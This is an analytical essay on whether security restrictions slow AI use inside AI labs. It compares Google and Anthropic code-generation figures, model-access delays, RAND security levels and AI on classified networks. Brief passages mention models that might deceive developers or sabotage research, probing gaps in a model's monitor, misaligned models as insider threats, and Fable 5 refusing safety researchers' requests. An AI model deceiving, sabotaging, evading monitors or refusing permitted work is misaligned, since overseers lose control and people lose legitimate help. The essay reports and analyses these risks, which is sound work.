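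The survey sets a low bar because it counts firms rather than people. A software company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where agents write most of the code. A firm with five employees also counts as much as Microsoft, and the category includes firms that don't make software.

All the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already used coding agents, so their answers can show how people work with agents but not how many people use them.

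Some companies publish their own counts of staff who use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that 8,500 employees of the payments company Stripe use its language-model tools daily. Google has said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers use agentic coding weekly.

Google gave that number during a public argument. On April 13, 2026, the programmer Steve Yegge posted about a conversation with a friend, a technical director who had been at Google for about 20 years. Yegge concluded that Google's engineers had adopted AI about as much as those at the tractor maker John Deere. He thought that across most of the industry, 20% of engineers make heavy use of agents, 20% refuse to use AI, and 60% still use chat-style tools. In the passage that Willison quotes, Yegge blamed a hiring freeze, which he said meant that nobody was arriving from other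 companies to tell Google how far behind it was.

A reply on Google's behalf gave the 40,000 figure and listed the in-house tools that staff could use, including custom models and versions of Google's Antigravity platform. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the post "pure clickbait". A week later Yegge wrote that people from several parts of Google had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed his account.

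Google and Yegge were measuring different things. Google counted 40,000 weekly users of agents, while Yegge put heavy users at 20% of its engineers. If these were the same people, Google would have 200,000 engineers, which is far too many. An engineer who asks an agent to fix one bug in a week is a weekly user, but Yegge wouldn't have counted that person as a heavy one. VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim* reports that he wanted Google to show how many tokens its engineers used and whether agents had replaced their older habits, and that he offered to retract his criticism if it could.

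The evidence on both sides is weak. Yegge relied on one director and some anonymous messages, and cited no survey for the industry pattern. Google didn't say how many engineers it has, so its number can't be converted into an adoption rate. Even if Yegge was right, Google's AI adoption was level with that of ordinary companies, not behind it.

### How much of the code AI writes

In February 2026, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said AI wrote about half of the company's code. In early 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said AI created nearly all of Anthropic's code. Android Authority presented the two statements together. They seem to be strong evidence that Google, which had barred most of its staff from using rival tools, had fallen well behind Anthropic, whose staff already had the tool they wanted.

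The gap is smaller in later figures. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers. Anthropic's figure for May was more than 80%, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code that Claude wrote | HotHardware |
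| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Nearly all | Code created with AI, in an executive's words | Android Authority |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote | HotHardware |
| Google | Late 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated | *Vibe Coding* |
| Google | February 2026 | About 50% | Code written with AI, in an executive's words | Android Authority |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | *Vibe Coding* |
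| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects | *Vibe Coding* |
| Stripe | By mid-2026 | More than 1,300 a week | Merged pull requests with no human-written code | *Vibe Coding* |

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI and Meta adopt AI more slowly than ordinary software firms. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* mentions that OpenAI has developed a coding agent for its own researchers, but not how much of their work the agent does. Mark Zuckerberg wanted AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026, according to a 2025 Mashable headline cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after developers merge it. It is unclear whether Meta reached that target.

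The figures in the table are less comparable than they look. Anthropic's share seems to fall from "nearly all" to a little over 80% within a few months, but its engineers probably didn't start writing more code by hand. Cherny was probably speaking loosely when he said "nearly all", and the later figure covers only merged code. Google's share rose by about 25 percentage points in the 16 months to February 2026 and then by another 25 in two months. AI use may have jumped that spring, but the finance chief and the chief executive may also have been counting different things.

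Redwood Research explains in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the share of code written by AI depends heavily on what a company counts. If an engineer has an agent write a script, runs it once and deletes it, counting that script raises the company's AI share without any change to its products. Redwood thinks the AI share of merged lines is a somewhat useful measure, but nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up, and AI could write much of the code while raising output only slightly.

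If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI takes over 80% of that work, it saves at most 24% of the week. The engineer has to spend part of the saved time reading what the AI wrote.

Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. HotHardware and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* both use 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. An agent can write 400 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50.

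### The changes that still need a person

AI wrote most of Google's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google published the 88% figure that month in a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model.

The two statements are consistent. Out of 100 changes of 50 lines each, AI might write 12 without help. In each of the other 88, an engineer might write 10 lines and AI 40. AI would then have written 4,120 of the 5,000 lines, or 82%, while a person took part in 88% of the changes.

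Google's 88% figure doesn't show that it is behind, either. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work. Directing an agent would count as steering it under Google's measure, so Anthropic might report a similarly high number if it used that measure. Stripe's pull requests contain no human-written code, but a person may have told the agent what to build, so Google could count many of those as steered too.

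Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Decrypt reports that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, was more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it measured the whole process and its result was less flattering. Both accounts could still be partly right. AI might do a large share of the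 work without changing the lab's overall pace, for instance if each new model takes more work than the last or if experiments have to wait for chips.

Even if a lab uses AI more heavily than any ordinary software firm, its research may not speed up much.

### How soon staff get a new model

Labs' clearest lead over ordinary software firms is early access to their own models. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before ordinary software firms got Fable 5, a model of the same class.

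*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June 2026, predicts that such gaps will continue, with public models three to six months behind the best internal ones. Labs may never release some models, and they release others late, with extra safeguards or at prices that limit outsiders' use. The essay appeared while the export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 off the market. That probably made the outlook seem worse than it was, since customers soon got the model back.

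According to the essay, these delays hardly mattered before Mythos because each model was only slightly better than the last. They may matter more now, since METR found in a pilot that a newer model helped a lot on open-ended research, though Hua found that losing access to one made little difference to everyday coding.

The essay also uses numbers from a forecasting model to show how a fixed delay could put outsiders further behind over time. In that forecast, the best internal model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the multipliers are 84 and 9. A three-month delay would then put outsiders behind by a factor of about nine, up from 1.4. The essay warns that this probably overstates the gap, and the numbers depend on AI progress speeding up as forecast.

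Pausing internal projects can also shorten the head start that a lab's employees have over customers. OpenAI still had many internal Astra projects on hold about two weeks before the public release, so the employees on those projects had little lead.

AI labs adopt their own models sooner than ordinary software firms do, but they adopt other companies' models later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software to businesses. Its engineers were using Claude Code by July 2025. Nine months later, most Google engineers still couldn't use it.

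A lab can also lose less by barring a public model if that model is already restricted. In the comments on the June essay, several AI safety researchers complained that Fable 5 refused some of their requests. One wrote that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, could use it only with strict filters on AI research. If those filters apply to rival labs too, a lab that bars Fable 5 from its most sensitive projects gives up less than the model's benchmark scores suggest.

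### Why Google was behind Anthropic

Google, which had restricted Claude Code, reported a lower AI share than Anthropic, but several other differences between the two companies could explain the gap.

The most important factor is probably the quality of a lab's own models. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current engineers and one former employee of Google DeepMind. The engineers said the company had failed to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals worked on agents. In August 2026 the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis said Google's models lagged significantly behind rivals' on coding-agent tests. Google conceded that it had to improve in coding. Its engineers would therefore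 probably have used AI less than Anthropic's even if both companies had had the same rule about outside tools.

Old code also affects how quickly a company adopts AI. Google's internal code looks very different from the public code that general coding agents learn from, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has much less old code. But many ordinary firms have old code as well. The support-software company's core program dates from 2012, and researchers compared its repositories created before and after 2022. Old code therefore helps explain why Google differs from Anthropic, but it explains less of the difference between labs and other firms.

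Management pressure, by contrast, encourages adoption, and Google applied a great deal of it. Its co-founder Sergey Brin required every engineer on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks. Google also tracked the use of its coding tool Jetski, ranked teams by it, and tied AI use to performance reviews, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026). Ordinary firms push just as hard. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone. At the support-software company, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

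A company that ranks teams by how much they use an AI tool gives engineers a reason to start agents on tasks that don't need them. Its adoption figures will therefore be somewhat too high, whether or not it is an AI lab.

AI labs can use their own models more cheaply than ordinary software firms can. An ordinary firm pays the vendor's price and may cap each employee's spending, as Uber does, while a lab pays only what it costs to run the model. But chips that a lab uses for its staff can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other models.

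Anthropic's engineers may also be better at using AI. Some of them built Claude Code and can fix whatever annoys them about it, and people who join an AI lab are likely to be keen on AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. It can't explain the whole difference, since Google has many skilled engineers too, including the DeepMind staff who preferred Claude.

### How much the security rules explain

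The best evidence that restrictions slowed Google comes from its DeepMind engineers. When people inside Google complained that only some teams had Claude, one proposal was to take it away from everyone. According to Shopifreaks, DeepMind objected and several engineers threatened to leave, which suggests that Claude made a difference to their work. The account is second-hand, though, and the engineers may have been defending their independence as much as their productivity.

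Even if the rule slowed Google, the slowdown was due to secrecy only if Google would have dropped the rule without the security concern. It might have kept the rule anyway to promote its own products.

Other evidence suggests that owning a model speeds adoption more than such rules slow it. The reported share of Google's code written by AI roughly tripled between late 2024 and April 2026, even though most of its staff apparently still lacked Claude Code at the end of that period. Engineers limited to Gemini still handed over most of their coding. Anthropic, using its own model, went from almost no AI-written code to more than 80% in 15 months. An ordinary firm can buy the same model only later and at a higher price, and can't have it trained on its own code as easily.

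Anthropic is a poor test of whether secrecy slows a lab, however, because its engineers lose little by using only in-house tools. Google's engineers had a weaker coding agent, so a similar rule hurt them more. This suggests that a restriction's effect depends mostly on whether the lab's own model can compete. The idea fits the available facts better than a flat claim that secrecy does or doesn't slow labs, but it relies heavily on comparing two companies that differ in many other ways.

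A security rule that slows a lab this year might also give it a better tool the next, because engineers who have to use a weak tool can help improve it through their complaints and logged sessions. According to Android Authority, Google told The Information that internal use of its tools had been "turbocharging" the development of its models. That is plausible, but Google had just barred its staff from a popular rival tool, so it had a strong reason to make this claim.

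Google's later figures can't settle the question. More of its engineers could use Claude by September 2026, and by October Google had a stronger model of its own, Gemini 4 Argon. Any rise in its AI share since the spring could have come from either change or from Brin's orders.

### Data that could separate the causes

Amazon could learn more by comparing its records from the months when it restricted outside tools with those from the months after, but it seems to have published no adoption figures for either period. The comparison alone would mislead, because new models came out and engineers gained experience in the meantime. Teams that had formal approval to use outside tools throughout could serve as a control group.

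To illustrate with invented numbers, teams without approval might merge 10 changes per engineer per week during the restriction and 12 afterward, while teams with approval go from 11 to 12. The approved teams gained one even though their rules stayed the same, so Amazon should attribute only one of the other teams' two extra weekly changes to the end of the restriction. The estimate would still be rough, since the teams Amazon approved may have differed from the rest to begin with.

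Microsoft could provide a similar test in reverse, because one large division lost Claude Code in June. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies how Microsoft engineers took up Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool early that year. Extending the study past June would show whether the division's engineers did less work with agents or switched to another tool.

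A randomized trial would be better. Google could have run one as it widened access to Claude, by choosing at random which of the engineers on the waiting list went first. To separate the effect of a weaker model from the effect of security controls, it would need these groups, all working on code that isn't secret:

| What the engineers may use | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Gemini only | The baseline |
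| Claude inside Google's own platform, with its quotas and file limits | The value of a better model, compared with Gemini only |
| Claude Code on ordinary business terms | The cost of Google's controls, compared with Claude inside its platform |

A trial on non-secret code would leave out the projects with the strictest security rules. Google could include some of those projects by testing an outside open-weight model on its own machines.

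The share of AI-written code would be a poor outcome to measure in such a trial, for the reasons Redwood gives. Delaney and colleagues suggest better measures that labs could report about their internal use of AI, including the fraction of software tasks that a model can solve in the company's real codebase, the computing power used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and spending on running AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. An ordinary software firm could calculate the first of these for its own code. If the firm and a lab each drew a few hundred finished tasks at random and had their permitted tools attempt them again, the two results would be more comparable than any pair of figures that companies have published so far. The tasks would still differ in difficulty, so each company would also need to run the same outside model on its sample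 for comparison, which a lab's security rules may forbid.

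## Would stronger security slow AI use inside labs?

Labs' current rules are mild compared with those needed to keep out a determined state. If a lab raised the security of its insights from about level 2 to level 4 or 5, its research would almost certainly slow down. Its staff's use of AI might slow less, because many of the strictest measures restrict people, and a model running inside the lab's own network can keep working.

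### How protection against states slows research

The case that such security would be very costly rests on five changes to a researcher's working life:

| Change | What a researcher would notice | Does it limit AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and agents may use the newest models, and for fewer kinds of experiment | Some work has to use an older model | Yes |
| More steps need approval | Waits before running an experiment, using a new tool or reopening a workspace that a false alarm has locked | Yes, because agents wait too |
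| Large results may not leave the secure system | Analysis has to happen inside it | Partly, because tools outside can't see the data |
| Researchers may talk to fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams | Dead ends that a colleague could have prevented | Partly, because assistants lose the same context |
| The lab limits research use of new models that it doesn't yet trust | Engineers work by hand or with an older model | Yes, directly |

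Safety research would probably suffer most from narrower access. Nobody has a general theory that predicts how advanced models behave, so much of the work is experimentation on the strongest model available. A researcher might train it in a new way to see how it responds, or look for gaps in the system that monitors it. A researcher limited to an older model could spend months on faults that the newest one doesn't have.

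Labs would limit exports because experiment results can reveal information about the weights. These limits would most hinder interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it can produce a great deal of internal data. In their draft standard for level 5, Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability work inside the weight enclaves because it needs direct access to the weights. Each new piece of code therefore has to go through the enclave's testing and signing.

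A check like that can slow an agent much more than it slows a person. Suppose an interpretability experiment takes 12 attempts, and the security check takes an hour each time (both numbers are invented). A researcher who writes each attempt by hand in an hour needs 12 hours without the check and 24 with it, twice as long. An agent that writes each attempt in 10 minutes needs two hours without the check and 14 with it, seven times as long. The agent is still faster than the researcher, but less than twice as fast, compared with six times as fast without the check.

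The restriction on untrusted models applies only to AI use. A lab can't fully trust a model if it can't rule out that the model would deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and it has had the least time to test its newest models. In early 2025, keeping such models out of research would have lost a lab little progress, since the experienced developers in METR's first experiment worked more slowly with AI. The loss grows as AI speeds up the rest of the lab's work, according to the earlier formula.

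Security rules that limit travel and conversation with colleagues would mainly affect people, because AI agents don't need to travel and don't pick up ideas over lunch or at conferences. Researchers who still had a good in-house agent might hand it a larger share of the work, even as the lab as a whole got slower.

### An agreed cost and a disputed price

RAND's experts agreed that high security costs a lot but disagreed about whether it is worth the cost. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the answer depends on how valuable a lab's secrets are.

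The experts also disagreed about measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against a foreign state.

Most of the burden at the upper levels comes from rules that have nothing to do with AI tools. RAND's summary of level 4 lists 39 new measures, and only one, a ban on vendor-hosted coding assistants, mentions such tools. Fourteen concern staff conduct or employees' physical surroundings. Employees would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, take vacations so that others can spot irregularities in their work, and be screened when they leave a secure room. At level 5 they could not work on insights from home, and the lab might have to house some of them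 on site.

Level 5 would also bar anyone from belonging to two of the top compartments. In the earlier example, Priya was the only person who could notice that Heron had already solved Quarry's problem. At level 5, her job would not exist if both projects were top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

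Level 3 would be a much smaller change. Its measures are similar to those security-conscious defense contractors already use, so a lab could adopt them and still look like an ordinary company.

*The Checklist* is a public safety plan that Sam Bowman wrote while leading a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It treats the company's ASL-4 security standard as roughly the most security Anthropic could put in place without heavily disrupting its research and products. A lab that met this standard, which is close to RAND's level 4, could stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states.

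A reply to the plan objected that this is too weak. The plan itself predicts that the weights of such models will become one of the most sought-after resources in history, and ASL-4 might not stop the states that want them most. There was little dispute that level 5 would be a heavy burden on a lab. A reply agreed, especially for a lab that introduced it in a hurry, but added that by then national security would be a major concern and labs would probably sell much less to the public.

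That last point matters because isolation does less harm to a lab with few outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues also expect that as labs approach fully automated AI research, a frontier model's economic value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the lab and less from customers. The lab, already inside the isolated environment, would then be its model's main user.

If only one lab adopts stronger security and its AI use slows as a result, it falls behind its rivals. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait before tightening security, even if all of them would prefer to be secure.

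### Moving the AI inside the walls

A lab can limit the slowdown by putting its model, code and researchers on the same isolated network. In the network Thiergart and colleagues designed for this purpose, models can run experiments without waiting for the full human review that code needs elsewhere. The network can also extend to offices in other cities, so researchers don't have to live near the data center, but every office must meet the same physical security standards.

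Careful design can also reduce the delay from checks. In the invented interpretability example, the agent could make its first ten attempts on a smaller model that doesn't need an enclave, then run only the last two on the protected model. That would take four hours instead of 14.

Isolation has some drawbacks that better design may not remove. Each enclave has to sit in a single building, and any transfer too large for its outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. A lab that can train only on the chips in one place might produce its next model later, so its staff would wait longer for a better assistant.

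Hosting the model inside solves only the secrecy problem. If the lab keeps a new model out of research because it doesn't trust the model, running it in a sealed network gives it access to more secrets. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. Many defenses against spies also work against misaligned models, but the first draft has no measures aimed at them in particular.

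### Security work that AI can do

AI could also make strict rules easier to run. The essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* starts from the basic principle that users should have only the access their work requires. Companies often grant broader access because very detailed permissions annoy staff and take a long time to set up. An AI could write separate permissions for every engineer and every agent, and revise them whenever a project changed.

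More precise rules would help with the pointless refusals that engineers complain about most. An overly broad rule might keep an agent out of a whole folder because one file in it is secret, when a precise rule would block only that file. Automated checks could also shorten the wait for approval. If the security check in the example took five minutes, the agent would finish its 12 attempts in three hours without working any differently.

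A model that grants permissions becomes a target, since an attacker who can mislead it doesn't need to break in anywhere else. A lab also can't let an untrusted model set the limits on that model's own access. The lab would have to use an older model that it trusts more, and the older model might miss things, as the one behind Anthropic's auto mode does.

### Waiting to switch on

A lab might avoid paying the full cost of level 5 until it needs it, by preparing in advance as the SL5 Task Force recommends. The group's figures for how quickly a prepared lab should be able to switch differ:

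| Where the group gives its aim | Time from decision to level 5 |
|---|---|
| The draft standard, March 2026 | Within six months |
| The SL5 Task Force's own web page | Three to six months |
| The director's staff page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart* | One to three months |

The two web pages are undated, so it is hard to tell whether the group has become more cautious. Even one month could be too long, because OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after warning about its hacking ability.

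Switching quickly also causes problems. OpenAI moved its research to stronger systems within weeks in the summer of 2026, and reported great cost and delay. It hadn't done the years of preparation that the task force recommends, but it was also aiming for much less than level 5. If a lab switched overnight, its staff would find that the new system blocked dozens of ordinary tasks, and the security team would have to either grant exceptions or leave staff stuck. A lab would find many of these gaps early if it did practice runs on a few projects.

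### AI on classified networks

Nuclear weapons laboratories and armed forces already work under rules like those in RAND's upper security levels. AI reached their classified networks later than it reached the public, but the delay for at least one model was only months.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons scientists got o3 a little over four months after its public release in April. By then OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5.

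When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the deal, it said that staff across the national laboratories were already regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Classified work got its model later than open work did, as one would expect at a lab from RAND's levels.

A four-month delay may matter more now than in 2025, judging by METR's pilot with two models released about that far apart. But an AI lab that owns its model could probably shorten the delay. Its model would start inside the security boundary, whereas Los Alamos had to negotiate with a vendor and move a supercomputer onto a new network.

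Other classified systems took longer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons program, opened a cloud service for secret data about weapons only in June 2026. NNSA (2026) described it as the first cloud environment authorized across the agency to process such data, and planned to run the service's first projects under a national program for AI in science.

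In the same month, NNSA (2026) also reported that Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle, went from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. The agency was promoting its own program. The team also used supercomputers and 3D printing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Still, the project suggests that a secretive organization can use AI in serious engineering.

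### How much people use it there

The best usage figures come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, including sensitive material. It opened in December 2025 and offers commercial models. Officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, said that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Those near-daily users make up about a sixth of a workforce that includes infantry and mechanics.

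Classified networks are behind in adopting frontier models. Officials said in September that they still planned to spread the models across the secret and top-secret networks. Some classified systems already had them, including Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system. Harper reports that more than 100,000 people use Maven, but not all of them necessarily use its language models.

New products also arrive slowly. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The public had been using ChatGPT since November 2022, but most of that gap is because the Pentagon opened the platform so late.

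Access to AI alone doesn't make people productive. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude at home and says they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil: programs can't connect to it, it has no access to the official's inbox, and the official can't build agents with it.

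This is one person's impression, and it partly conflicts with Harper's report that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform by April. The official may have meant agents that work in other programs, such as email, which are more useful and riskier. Either way, the complaint concerns a system for unclassified work, so classification can't explain it. The Pentagon could be slow to connect its systems even when no secrets are involved.

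A lab at level 4 or 5 would start from a better position because its engineers could build agents for their own network and connect them to the code, logs and computing cluster. But Los Alamos and the Pentagon have decades of experience with isolated networks and a workforce that accepts clearances. AI labs have neither, so their staff might find the same rules more disruptive.

These organizations also show how hard it can be to change models inside a secure system. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, it had to remove Claude from its classified systems. By September it had moved about 90% of that work to other models, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Most of the developers in Hua's study, by contrast, quickly switched to another Claude model when they lost Fable 5. Their coding agent had a menu of models,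 so switching was much easier than in a military system built around one.

### Does confinement improve a lab's own tools?

At level 5, nearly all of a lab's research would happen inside its boundary, so the speed of that research would depend on the quality of the lab's own model. If that model trailed by as much as the older model did in METR's pilot, engineers would do comparable tasks at little more than half the speed.

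Restricting engineers to their lab's own tool might help it catch up with outside tools, if the lab uses their complaints and logged sessions to improve it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on their own coding agents, which are now popular elsewhere, but that may only be because labs with good tools don't need anyone else's.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that limiting staff to in-house models can hold down AI use. Before it adopted commercial models, its staff used ones developed at places such as the Air Force's research laboratory, and only about 80,000 people used generative AI. That number rose about twentyfold in less than two years. Better models, a new platform and pressure from senior officials all contributed, so the in-house tools don't fully explain the low starting point. Samsung had also relied on an in-house model before it brought in outside ones. Neither organization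 could train a frontier model, so relying on its own models gave it little to build on.

Confining staff to their own lab's AI can also keep them from seeing that it has fallen behind rivals' models, which they would need to know to catch up. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. A lab whose staff never use a rival's agent could make the same mistake.

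In-house tools can also be less secure. Millions of people use a popular public program, and some of them find and report its flaws. A lab's private replacement has a few thousand users at most, so more of its flaws stay hidden until an attacker finds them. AI that searches code for weaknesses should reduce this problem, but attackers can use it too.

An AI lab could keep another company's model for comparison by installing it on its own computers, as Los Alamos did. Los Alamos could do this because OpenAI was willing to trust a government laboratory with a copy of its weights. OpenAI seems unlikely to do the same for a competitor like Anthropic, so an AI lab would probably have to use an open-weight model instead.
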